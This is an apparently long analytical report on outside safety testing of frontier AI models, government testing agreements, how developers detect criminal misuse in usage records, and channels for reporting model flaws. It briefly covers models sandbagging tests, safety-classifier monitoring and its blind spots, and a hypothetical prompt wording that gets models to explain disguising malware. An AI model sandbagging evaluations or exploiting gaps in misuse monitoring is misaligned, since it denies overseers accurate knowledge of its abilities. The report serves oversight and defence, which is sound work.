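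The probabilities in level 2 show how access can make a test more precise. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in every thousand tries. A black-box tester who asks 300 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it, because 0.999^300 is about 0.74. A tester who can see the probabilities doesn't have to wait for the answer to turn up. The model writes one token at a time, so the tester can feed it the dangerous answer, read off the probability of each token given the earlier ones, and multiply them:

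P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | tokens 1 to n − 1)

This gives a probability of one in a thousand without repeated sampling. However, the tester must already know the dangerous answer, and the result covers only that exact wording. The method suits short answers much better than an attack with 32 steps.

The third level could help testers detect sandbagging, which may leave signs in the model's internal calculations. White-box methods have proved useful on models whose weights are public, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried them on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues.

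The paper argues that developers could clearly offer level 2 already, because they have provided many of its parts before. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of how they worked and where they were weak. But the paper's examples come from different arrangements between 2022 and 2025, so they don't show that any one tester received all the parts.

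The paper is also unclear about how much time level 1 testers get. Its table gives them at least 20 business days, which it says elsewhere is enough to rerun tests or design their own, yet its text says they lack the time to do either. Testers should therefore state how many days they had, as well as their level of access.

More of one kind of access does not fully make up for less of another. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer attempts to get a precise result, which helps when time is short. But long internal reports are of little use to a tester who has five days to read them and run the tests.

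### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In the United States, CAISI has agreements to test models from five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. It has renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

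By then, NIST said, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the total doesn't show how many evaluations came early enough to influence a release decision. Developers often provided CAISI with versions whose safeguards had been reduced or removed.

Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a specialist could check a model's answer against secret information, for example about weapons, that the developer's staff aren't allowed to see.

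The public learns much less from this arrangement. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI published some findings anyway but then stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reports. Without published results, outsiders can't judge whether the tests were good or whether the developer acted on what they found.

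### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The government was reacting to models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns tasks to federal agencies but doesn't require developers to submit a model. It also states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

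The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work on testing and had 60 days to complete it. They had to create a classified way to measure how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

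Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Some news reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, describe it more loosely as access before release. But developers may release a strong model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected partners first, so the government may get a model long before the public does.

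The planned window had been 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser quoted by Federal News Network, welcomed the cut to 30 because companies could fit the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He said lawyers had told him these were calendar days. That is about 21 business days, close to the 20 in the European code. However, the European figure is a minimum for most tests, while the American one is a maximum, so a three-day review would also fit the order.

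Sacks also wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a meaningful jump in cyber ability, not for incremental versions of existing ones. That would save work, but a small change in version number can come with a large change in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Someone has to run at least a quick test on each new version to find out whether it needs a full one.

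The administration said it had finished the framework by the August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The order gives the framework's outline but leaves out practical details, such as what happens if the government finds a serious danger on day 29.

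The order's tests also cover only hacking, so they would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets, and that a review could miss risks if major developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the window is too short.

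### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026, UK AISI's access to new models led to a dispute with Washington. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

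A senior US official said the White House wanted American systems to be secure before foreign partners received the models. This concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because every extra person with access is another possible leak. But it also applies to the American companies that get early access as trusted partners, and UK AISI already had experience testing such models.

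It isn't clear how much testing the request prevented. Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint takes this as a sign that the company was following the request, but Anthropic may have had other reasons. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month, before the request became public. He also wrote that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test a range of models that represented big jumps in ability.

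In October the administration reportedly dropped the request, leaving developers free to share models with the institute before release. The report comes from one Telegraph article, which Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' requests for comment, so the reversal is less well established than the original request.

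The order of testing matters because release dates limit the total time. If the American review took the full 30 days and the developer refused to delay its launch, UK AISI could be left with a few days or none. The developer could then lose both a second opinion and the institute's own tests, including its simulated networks. Both governments could test at the same time if the developer had enough staff to support them and the US government accepted the security risk.

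### Embedded evaluators and independence

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company instead of receiving a nearly finished model for a week. They could prepare tests while the model was still in training and repeat them as it changed, which could largely solve the problem of short testing windows.

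But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's assumptions, and they still need the company's permission to work there. In November 2026 the Associated Press observed that Amodei and Altman had been promoting independent evaluation firms, but that the companies could limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. The pledges will be much more valuable if evaluators can publish unwelcome findings without losing access.

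Leading developers separately promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The promise is part of a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in late September. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. It will oversee their internal control teams and assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord. The auditors may never test a model themselves, since they could do much of their work by checking a company's procedures. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

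Evaluators have also begun to set standards for their own work. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, as setting out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the properties they report on. The standard also recommends that they receive information about the model's training, the developer's earlier test results and known vulnerabilities. With conditions like these, an evaluator can refuse a job that would require it to endorse a conclusion it couldn't check.

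Even an evaluator with good access may not be independent. A firm that depends on a developer for its fees and for access to the next model has a reason to describe a bad result gently. The two sides could limit this pressure by agreeing, before the test starts, on terms for payment and publication that don't depend on the result. A developer could also keep the tested version of the model available afterwards. Charnock and colleagues argue that this would let other evaluators repeat the test and make it harder for the developer to report only its best runs.

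Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but they can come under political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. More money would help such a small centre, but publishing its methods and less sensitive results would do more to reassure critics, because outsiders could check them.

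### The case for outside testing and the objections to it

The main argument for outside testing is that developers have a strong commercial interest in releasing their models. Even honest staff may stop looking once a test gives the answer they hoped for. They can also share blind spots, since those who choose which dangers to test for often work with those who build the tests. An outsider with different expertise may try something that nobody in the company had considered.

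Government testers also have knowledge that companies can't hire or buy. An intelligence agency may know which stage of an attack is holding a hostile group back, and could build a test around that stage without telling the developer why. The order's classified measure of hacking ability could work this way. But a developer who receives only a score may not know what to fix, so the testers need to find a version of the result they can share.

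A test lasting less than a week can give false comfort. Outside testers can prepare between releases by building tests on earlier models and automating the scoring, and they can keep testing after release, as CAISI's agreements allow. These steps don't help much when a new model has an unfamiliar ability, because testers then need time to invent a test. For a model with a large jump in ability, developers should allow at least the 20 business days in the European code. Testers who get less time should report a failure to find danger as only weak evidence that the model is safe.

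Outside testing also creates security risks. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, and a careless one could leak a way past the safeguards. With enough access to the model's probabilities, a tester might work out secret details of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it through a controlled connection. It can also give them accounts that expire automatically, log everything they do, and require them to read the most sensitive documents on site. These measures address most of the concern about the first two levels of access. They are less convincing for the third, because testers who can see a model's internal calculations have a better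 chance of reconstructing parts of it. Some tools could hide those details while still allowing the test, but they remain too slow and cumbersome for developers to use at scale.

The Congressional Research Service warns that federal agencies could become another target for attackers if they collect sensitive details about every leading model in one place. Agencies could reduce this risk by testing on the developers' servers and deleting what they no longer need. Testing on those servers would not work for every classified test, because the agency might not want the developer to see its questions.

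The work also takes up the time of a developer's staff, who have to set up access, answer questions and supervise the test, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle communication and using a common standard, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail each time. This seems a small amount of work for a company about to release a model it suspects is dangerous.

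The hardest problem is that voluntary testing depends on the developer's goodwill. A company can refuse to take part, offer only a few days or stop inviting a tester whose findings it dislikes. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the American framework may still be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. The government has shown it can apply such pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

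Pressure of this kind may get a company to take part, but it doesn't guarantee the tester enough days, a version of the model without safeguards, or the right to publish. It can also discourage testing, as when Washington asked developers to withhold models from the British institute. A legal duty to allow testing could set the terms in advance, but it would need security exceptions and a tester with enough staff.

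## Finding misuse in a developer's usage records, and what the records miss

A developer can check the assumptions behind its safety tests against a released model's usage records. But criminal requests are a tiny share of the total, and many look like ordinary work.

### From millions of conversations to a documented case

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve safeguards, and share what they have learned when it is relevant to others.

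Detection relies heavily on classifiers, because no staff could read every conversation. Even a good classifier raises many false alarms. In an invented example, people hold 100 million conversations with a model in a day, and 1,000 of them are criminal. A classifier that catches 90% of the criminal conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 criminal conversations and about a million innocent ones. If the developer reduces false alarms to one in 10,000 innocent conversations, the classifier will still wrongly flag about 10,000, and about 8% of all flagged conversations will be criminal.

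Developers can improve these odds by grouping similar activity across conversations and accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produce daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. The cluster of accounts showed a business with departments, staff and targets, very little of which would have been visible from a single translation request.

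Some cases begin with outside leads, which Anthropic gets from intelligence partners and by searching public sources. A tip can make searching the usage records much easier, because an investigator who has a web address or a phrase from a scam message can look for it directly.

Human investigators then work out the purpose of the activity, which often means following leads outside the company's own records. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the inquiry began with some AI-generated social media posts. It led to a supposed expert institute in Israel, which a classifier could not have found even if it had flagged the posts. The institute had a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia.

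Attribution usually depends on small clues. OpenAI linked one set of accounts to mainland China partly because their users wrote in Simplified Chinese and were mostly active during mainland business hours, although the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company. Sometimes users disclose what they do. One user in the Cambodian network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

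Technical skill also used to be a useful clue to who was behind an attack, since few groups could run a complex one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that it no longer is, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. Anthropic still linked one espionage operation to Russia, based on the operator's language, methods and choice of targets, and on public reporting about a known group.

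The developer then bans the accounts, but the people behind them can come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban. The account holder may also be a victim. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Disabling the key stops the attack but also cuts off a customer who did nothing wrong, and the thief may have other keys.

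Privacy limits every step. Most flagged conversations belong to innocent people, as the invented figures show, so a developer that respects its users has to restrict how many its staff open. It can have software summarise groups of similar conversations with names removed, and let investigators read the originals only when a summary is alarming. Deleting old conversations also protects users, but it destroys evidence. An investigator who learns in October about a fraud that began in March may find that the records from the first months are gone. Investigators also can't search a business customer's past conversations if the developer has promised not to store any.

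Privacy also limits what outsiders can check, because developers remove identifying details before they publish a misuse report. Readers have to trust that the developer interpreted the original conversations correctly.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Most published misuse reports describe a few cases in detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, is closer to a survey. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

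Anthropic summarized what each account's user had done. The researchers extracted the attack methods from these summaries and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, or broad aims, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques, with 13,873 observations in total.

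That averages 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. The data therefore seem to record each technique about once per account, however often the person used it, so the 13,873 observations are not a count of attacks.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, by adding three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's harmful intent is, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection |
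| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and how the person reached it; automated access and coding agents score highest |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, based on classifiers' ratings and investigators' judgement |

Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch incomplete cases. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent uses the model to build working malware, but Anthropic has no evidence of a victim yet. With invented scores of 30, 25 and 0, the sum is 55, while the product is zero. Adding also catches an inexperienced user who produces a dangerous program by accident.

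The drawback is that very different accounts can get the same total. A score of 45 could belong to a determined criminal who achieved little or to a careless experimenter who nearly caused a disaster. The researchers accept that their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts (67.3%) used the model to write malware, the most common use. Nearly 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

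The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was r = 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The most skilled users averaged about 20 techniques and the least skilled about 16. Skill was hardly a better guide, as its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28.

The researchers learned more from what people did with the model. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk nearly as well. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the others to use the model for tasks such as extracting stored passwords or connecting remotely to other machines. Some of these comparisons rest on very few accounts, though. Fewer than 12 accounts used the model for remote connections.

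Testers could therefore check hundreds of separate techniques and still learn little about the most dangerous users. Tests of work inside a compromised network, such as those UK AISI runs on simulated networks, come closer to what those users want AI to do.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the year to 56.1% in the second. The techniques also shifted toward higher risk. Searching for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that people are using AI more in live attacks, without having become more skilled themselves.

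### Weaknesses in the study

Chance can't explain the rise. The difference was 22.6 percentage points, and if each half of the year supplied about half of the accounts, random variation would typically shift it by only three or four. However, the typical account may not have changed very much. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would move that many accounts over the threshold.

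A more serious problem is how accounts were selected. The data include only accounts that Anthropic noticed, investigated and banned, and that had enough detail for the researchers to match to the catalogue. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and left would probably be missed more often than someone who worked with the model for weeks. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all cyber misuse is high-risk. It also can't support the researchers' claim that more people are using AI for cyber operations, because the number of accounts in the study depends on Anthropic's staff and tools as well as on the number of attackers.

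The selection may also have weakened the correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its risk. If the selection mostly left out accounts with few techniques and little risk, the sample covered a narrower range, which usually shrinks a correlation. Among all misusers, the correlation might be somewhat stronger than the sample's r = 0.27.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the rise. If Anthropic made its classifiers better at spotting work inside networks halfway through the year, it would find more high-risk accounts in the second half even if attackers had changed nothing. Anthropic could test this by running the same classifiers over the conversations from both halves, if it kept those conversations. It could also look separately at accounts it found through outside tips, which depend less on its own tools.

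Another possible cause is that the model itself improved. The vulnerability part of the score depends on how much the model could help with the harm, so if Claude became more capable during the year, the same request from the same kind of person could score higher. That would still be a real increase in risk, but it would come from the model, and the remedy would be better safeguards and tests for new models.

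Claude also helped grade the accounts, rating each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. This is difficult even for an expert, because a beginner might paste in a professional's code and a professional might write lazy prompts. Random mistakes in these grades would push the correlation between skill and risk towards zero, which could partly explain why it is so low.

The researchers tested how much Claude's skill grades affected the ranking by removing technical skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that the grades did not decide the ranking. It doesn't show that the rest of the score is accurate, since the score also uses classifiers' ratings, and classifiers helped find the accounts. A stronger check would be for human investigators to score a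 random sample of accounts without seeing the automatic ratings.

The finding about lateral movement is also partly built into the score. Someone moving around a victim's network has already done some damage, which should raise the impact part of the score, so the gap of nearly 10 points is not independent proof that these accounts caused more harm. Comparing the scores with the harm to victims would provide better evidence, but Anthropic often can't see that harm.

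Despite these faults, the study is useful for choosing what to test. It clearly shows that some people use a commercial model inside compromised networks, and test-builders can act on that without knowing the exact share. The trend it reports is less certain.

### How OpenAI's reports differ

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had described more than 40 networks since it began publishing misuse reports in February 2024. OpenAI counts networks, while Anthropic's study counts accounts. A network can contain one account or many, so the totals can't show which company has more misuse.

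OpenAI's reports also concentrate more on scams and covert influence operations, where much of the output becomes public, so investigators can look up posts and see how many views they received. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from one operation received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. A test of how well a model writes propaganda would miss this, because the main difficulty was often getting people to read it.

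The evidence on scams is weaker. OpenAI learned about the Cambodian network mainly from what the scammers typed. Judging by their messages, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Scammers may exaggerate or invent figures to impress their bosses.

The same problem arose in OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 on a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their achievements. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says they also asked it to find incidents they could take credit for but had not been involved in. A developer that believed the internal reports would build tests around harms the operation had not caused.

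OpenAI nevertheless had outside evidence that this operation mattered, because politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its material. OpenAI gave it the second-highest rating on an impact scale that researchers had developed, a rating it had not given any operation before. Yet *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operation's impact therefore doesn't measure how much the model helped.

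A developer's records may not show what a user did after the model refused a request. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. A safeguard test would correctly count the refusal as a success, but if the user hadn't returned, the records would have contained no sign that the campaign had gone ahead.

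Anthropic's September 2026 report, like OpenAI's, is a collection of cases. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber attacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. In the study of 832 accounts, by contrast, the four tactics that Guru and colleagues place late in an attack made up only 8.7% of observations.

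Misuse may have changed between the two periods, but the choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel activity and that the cases are not typical. This is a sensible way to look for new threat scenarios, because a single case can show that something is possible, but cases chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating how common anything is.

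Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which it notes have safeguards against harmful cyber work. Those safeguards may well explain the finding. However, criminals also had less chance to use Mythos because Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners, and Anthropic might have missed some who did use it.

### Misuse that never reaches the records

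Goldstein and Sastry raised the problem that undetected misuse can skew tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it to sort stolen files. If the developer catches 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, its data will contain 200 malware writers and 10 file sorters. A test-builder who trusted those numbers would think writing malware was 20 times as common as sorting stolen files, when the two are equally common.

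A similar problem may affect the study of 832 accounts. Malware is often easy to recognise, but a person exploring a network could be a criminal or a security professional hired by its owner. Anthropic runs a verification programme for legitimate security work because the same request can come from either. If its classifiers are more cautious about flagging such requests, the small share of accounts found using the model inside networks could be an undercount.

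A developer can roughly estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose classifiers find 400 malicious accounts in a month, outside tips lead to 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers caught 20 of the 50 accounts found from tips, or 40%. If they catch 40% of all malicious accounts, the true total is about 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 430 different accounts, so about 570 have gone undetected.

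This works only if the two methods find cases independently. Partners and classifiers are both likely to notice careless criminals, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed cases too low. The estimate would also leave out people who hide well from both. The calculation is still worth doing because it gives a minimum, and many developers might otherwise have no estimate.

Checking requests one at a time also misses harm that someone has spread over many harmless-looking requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* by tracking a user's requests over time.

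People also move between models. In OpenAI's Chinese law enforcement case, the operators ran AI models on their own machines, and OpenAI learned of these models only because one person put internal reports into ChatGPT.

A developer's usage records miss nearly all use of an openly released model. People who run it privately can also remove its filters and train away its refusals, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* explains. A company that hosts an open model for others may keep some records, but a careful criminal can avoid such companies.

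The missing evidence matters more because open models are not far behind closed ones. The same work cites estimates that they trail the best closed models by six months to a year. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Those figures will have changed, but with a lag of that length, a kind of misuse that a developer observes today on a closed model may be possible within a year on a model that nobody monitors. Developers of open models could therefore build tests from closed developers' cases and run them before their own next release, while they can still decide not to publish the weights.

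Some behaviour that the developer detects also goes unrecorded because the catalogue has no category for it. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, decides where to go next and acts without waiting for a human. The espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

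The researchers recorded only techniques that they could match to the catalogue, so the fact that all 13,873 observations fitted it doesn't show that the catalogue is complete. Guru and colleagues recognise the gap and are discussing new categories with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK. Until those exist, investigators should keep a plain description of each case beside its list of techniques, because the description can record the order of events and who made each decision.

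### Estimating the chance of a new technique

Statistics can help with a narrower question, which is how many new techniques a developer should expect among the misuse that it is able to detect. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War. Let N be the number of observations and N₁ the number of techniques that appear exactly once among them. Then:

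P(the next observation is a new technique) ≈ N₁ / N

The reason is that if you remove one observation from the data, its technique will be missing from the rest only if it appeared nowhere else. If you do this for each observation in turn, the removed observation's technique will look new N₁ times out of N.

In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 observations of 400 techniques, and 50 of the techniques appear only once. The estimated chance that the next observation involves a technique the developer has not seen before is 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%. If the next account has 17 roughly independent observations, the chance that at least one involves a new technique is 1 − 0.995^17, or about 8%.

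Anthropic's published totals don't include N₁, the number of techniques observed only once, but it must be less than 482 because the 482 recorded techniques account for 13,873 observations. The estimate is therefore below 482 ÷ 13,873, or 3.5%. On this measure, at least 96% of new observations should involve techniques that Anthropic has already recorded.

The formula assumes that the next observation will arrive in the same way as the earlier ones, through the same classifiers, investigators and catalogue. A technique that the classifiers never flag will not appear even once, so it adds nothing to N₁. The formula therefore cannot show that Anthropic has seen nearly all the ways people misuse its models.

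If another 5,000 uses of techniques went undetected at the invented developer, all of them techniques missing from its data, the estimate would still be 0.5%. But the chance that the next act of misuse, detectable or not, would use a technique new to the developer would be about a third. For an open model without usage records, N is zero, so the estimate can't be calculated.

The estimate also treats all new techniques alike, although one of them might do more harm than hundreds of familiar ones (the section on turning cases into tests discusses severity). And it assumes that attackers' habits stay much the same, which is doubtful just after a release, when people are discovering what a stronger model can do.

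Tracking the figure over time is still useful. If N₁/N jumps after a new model comes out, people may be finding new uses for the model, and the test suite probably needs attention. A jump after the developer installs a better classifier can be a good sign, because the classifier may be detecting misuse that was already happening.

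## Passing reports of misuse and flaws between organisations

Rival companies and outside researchers may know about misuse and flaws that a developer's own usage records miss. Outsiders can report flaws to companies, and companies can share information privately. People set up both channels mainly to get problems fixed, and a report that is good enough to fix a problem may not be good enough to build a test from.

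### An outsider finds a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a way to word requests that gets models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to explain how to disguise malware. She can't report a misuse case because she has no evidence that any criminal has used it, but she can write a flaw report, which is a report that someone can make an AI system violate its safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred.

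A researcher who finds a flaw or a case of misuse must first find out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems belong to AI companies, public databases and security bodies such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws. Many of the researchers they talked to did not know that Anthropic and OpenAI already had reporting channels.

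It is also hard to tell what each channel accepts. Google defines four kinds of prompt-based attack, but its reward programme covers only three. OpenAI has more than one form that may cover the same problem.

The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information, as OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 kinds and the AI Incident Database's 19 fields cover 9. To report to all three companies and CERT/CC, our researcher would have to fill in at least 30 required fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

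A researcher who reports a flaw might prefer to stay anonymous, since her experiments may have broken the companies' terms of use. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

If someone reports a flaw only to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might never learn of it. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for passing reports on, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors.

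Even OpenAI might struggle to act on such a report. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, for example through the company's website or another firm's product. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the system that these researchers built, replaces the separate forms with a single one. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

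1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the person answers "yes" to the third question, the process ends and the site directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Our researcher would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so hers should be classed as a vulnerability report.

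She then sees only the questions relevant to that kind of report. Six fields are compulsory, and the full version has up to 30. When she finishes, the site produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients based on the models and type of flaw she has named. Her list should therefore include all three companies, and probably a security body and one or two databases. She can change the list, or download the file and send it herself.

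The site does not store the reports by default. This is sensible, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

CERT/CC is one possible recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs among software companies. Experts there review incoming reports and, if they think a report warrants action, arrange for the affected developers to be told. Unlike an automatic mailing list, a human coordinator can notice that a flaw extends to products the reporter never tried.

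FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when the team released it on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it generated a list of recipients and a file to download.

Some evidence suggests that people can use the form. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had previously found, and the team fixed the problems they pointed out. But the paper leaves to future research whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

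A standard format doesn't guarantee a clear report. A sample report in the paper describes an attack that extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models by combining ordinary customer settings. The field for the affected system names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the specific results in the description are for two other models, ada and babbage. A developer who relied on that field might test the wrong model.

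### Reward programmes and incident databases

Some companies pay people who find flaws, through programmes known as bug bounties. OpenAI runs one through the company Bugcrowd, and Google and Microsoft have their own. These programmes can give test designers a working attack on a real product, because finders have to show that a flaw exists to be paid.

Bug bounties are of limited use for learning about misuse. Longpre and colleagues note that many programmes exclude harmful content and misuse, and that Anthropic's programme for model safety was open only to invited participants. People who hunt for bounties also look for what companies pay for. A company that pays for reports of ways to steal its model weights will hear about those, but probably not about a scam business that uses its model to translate messages.

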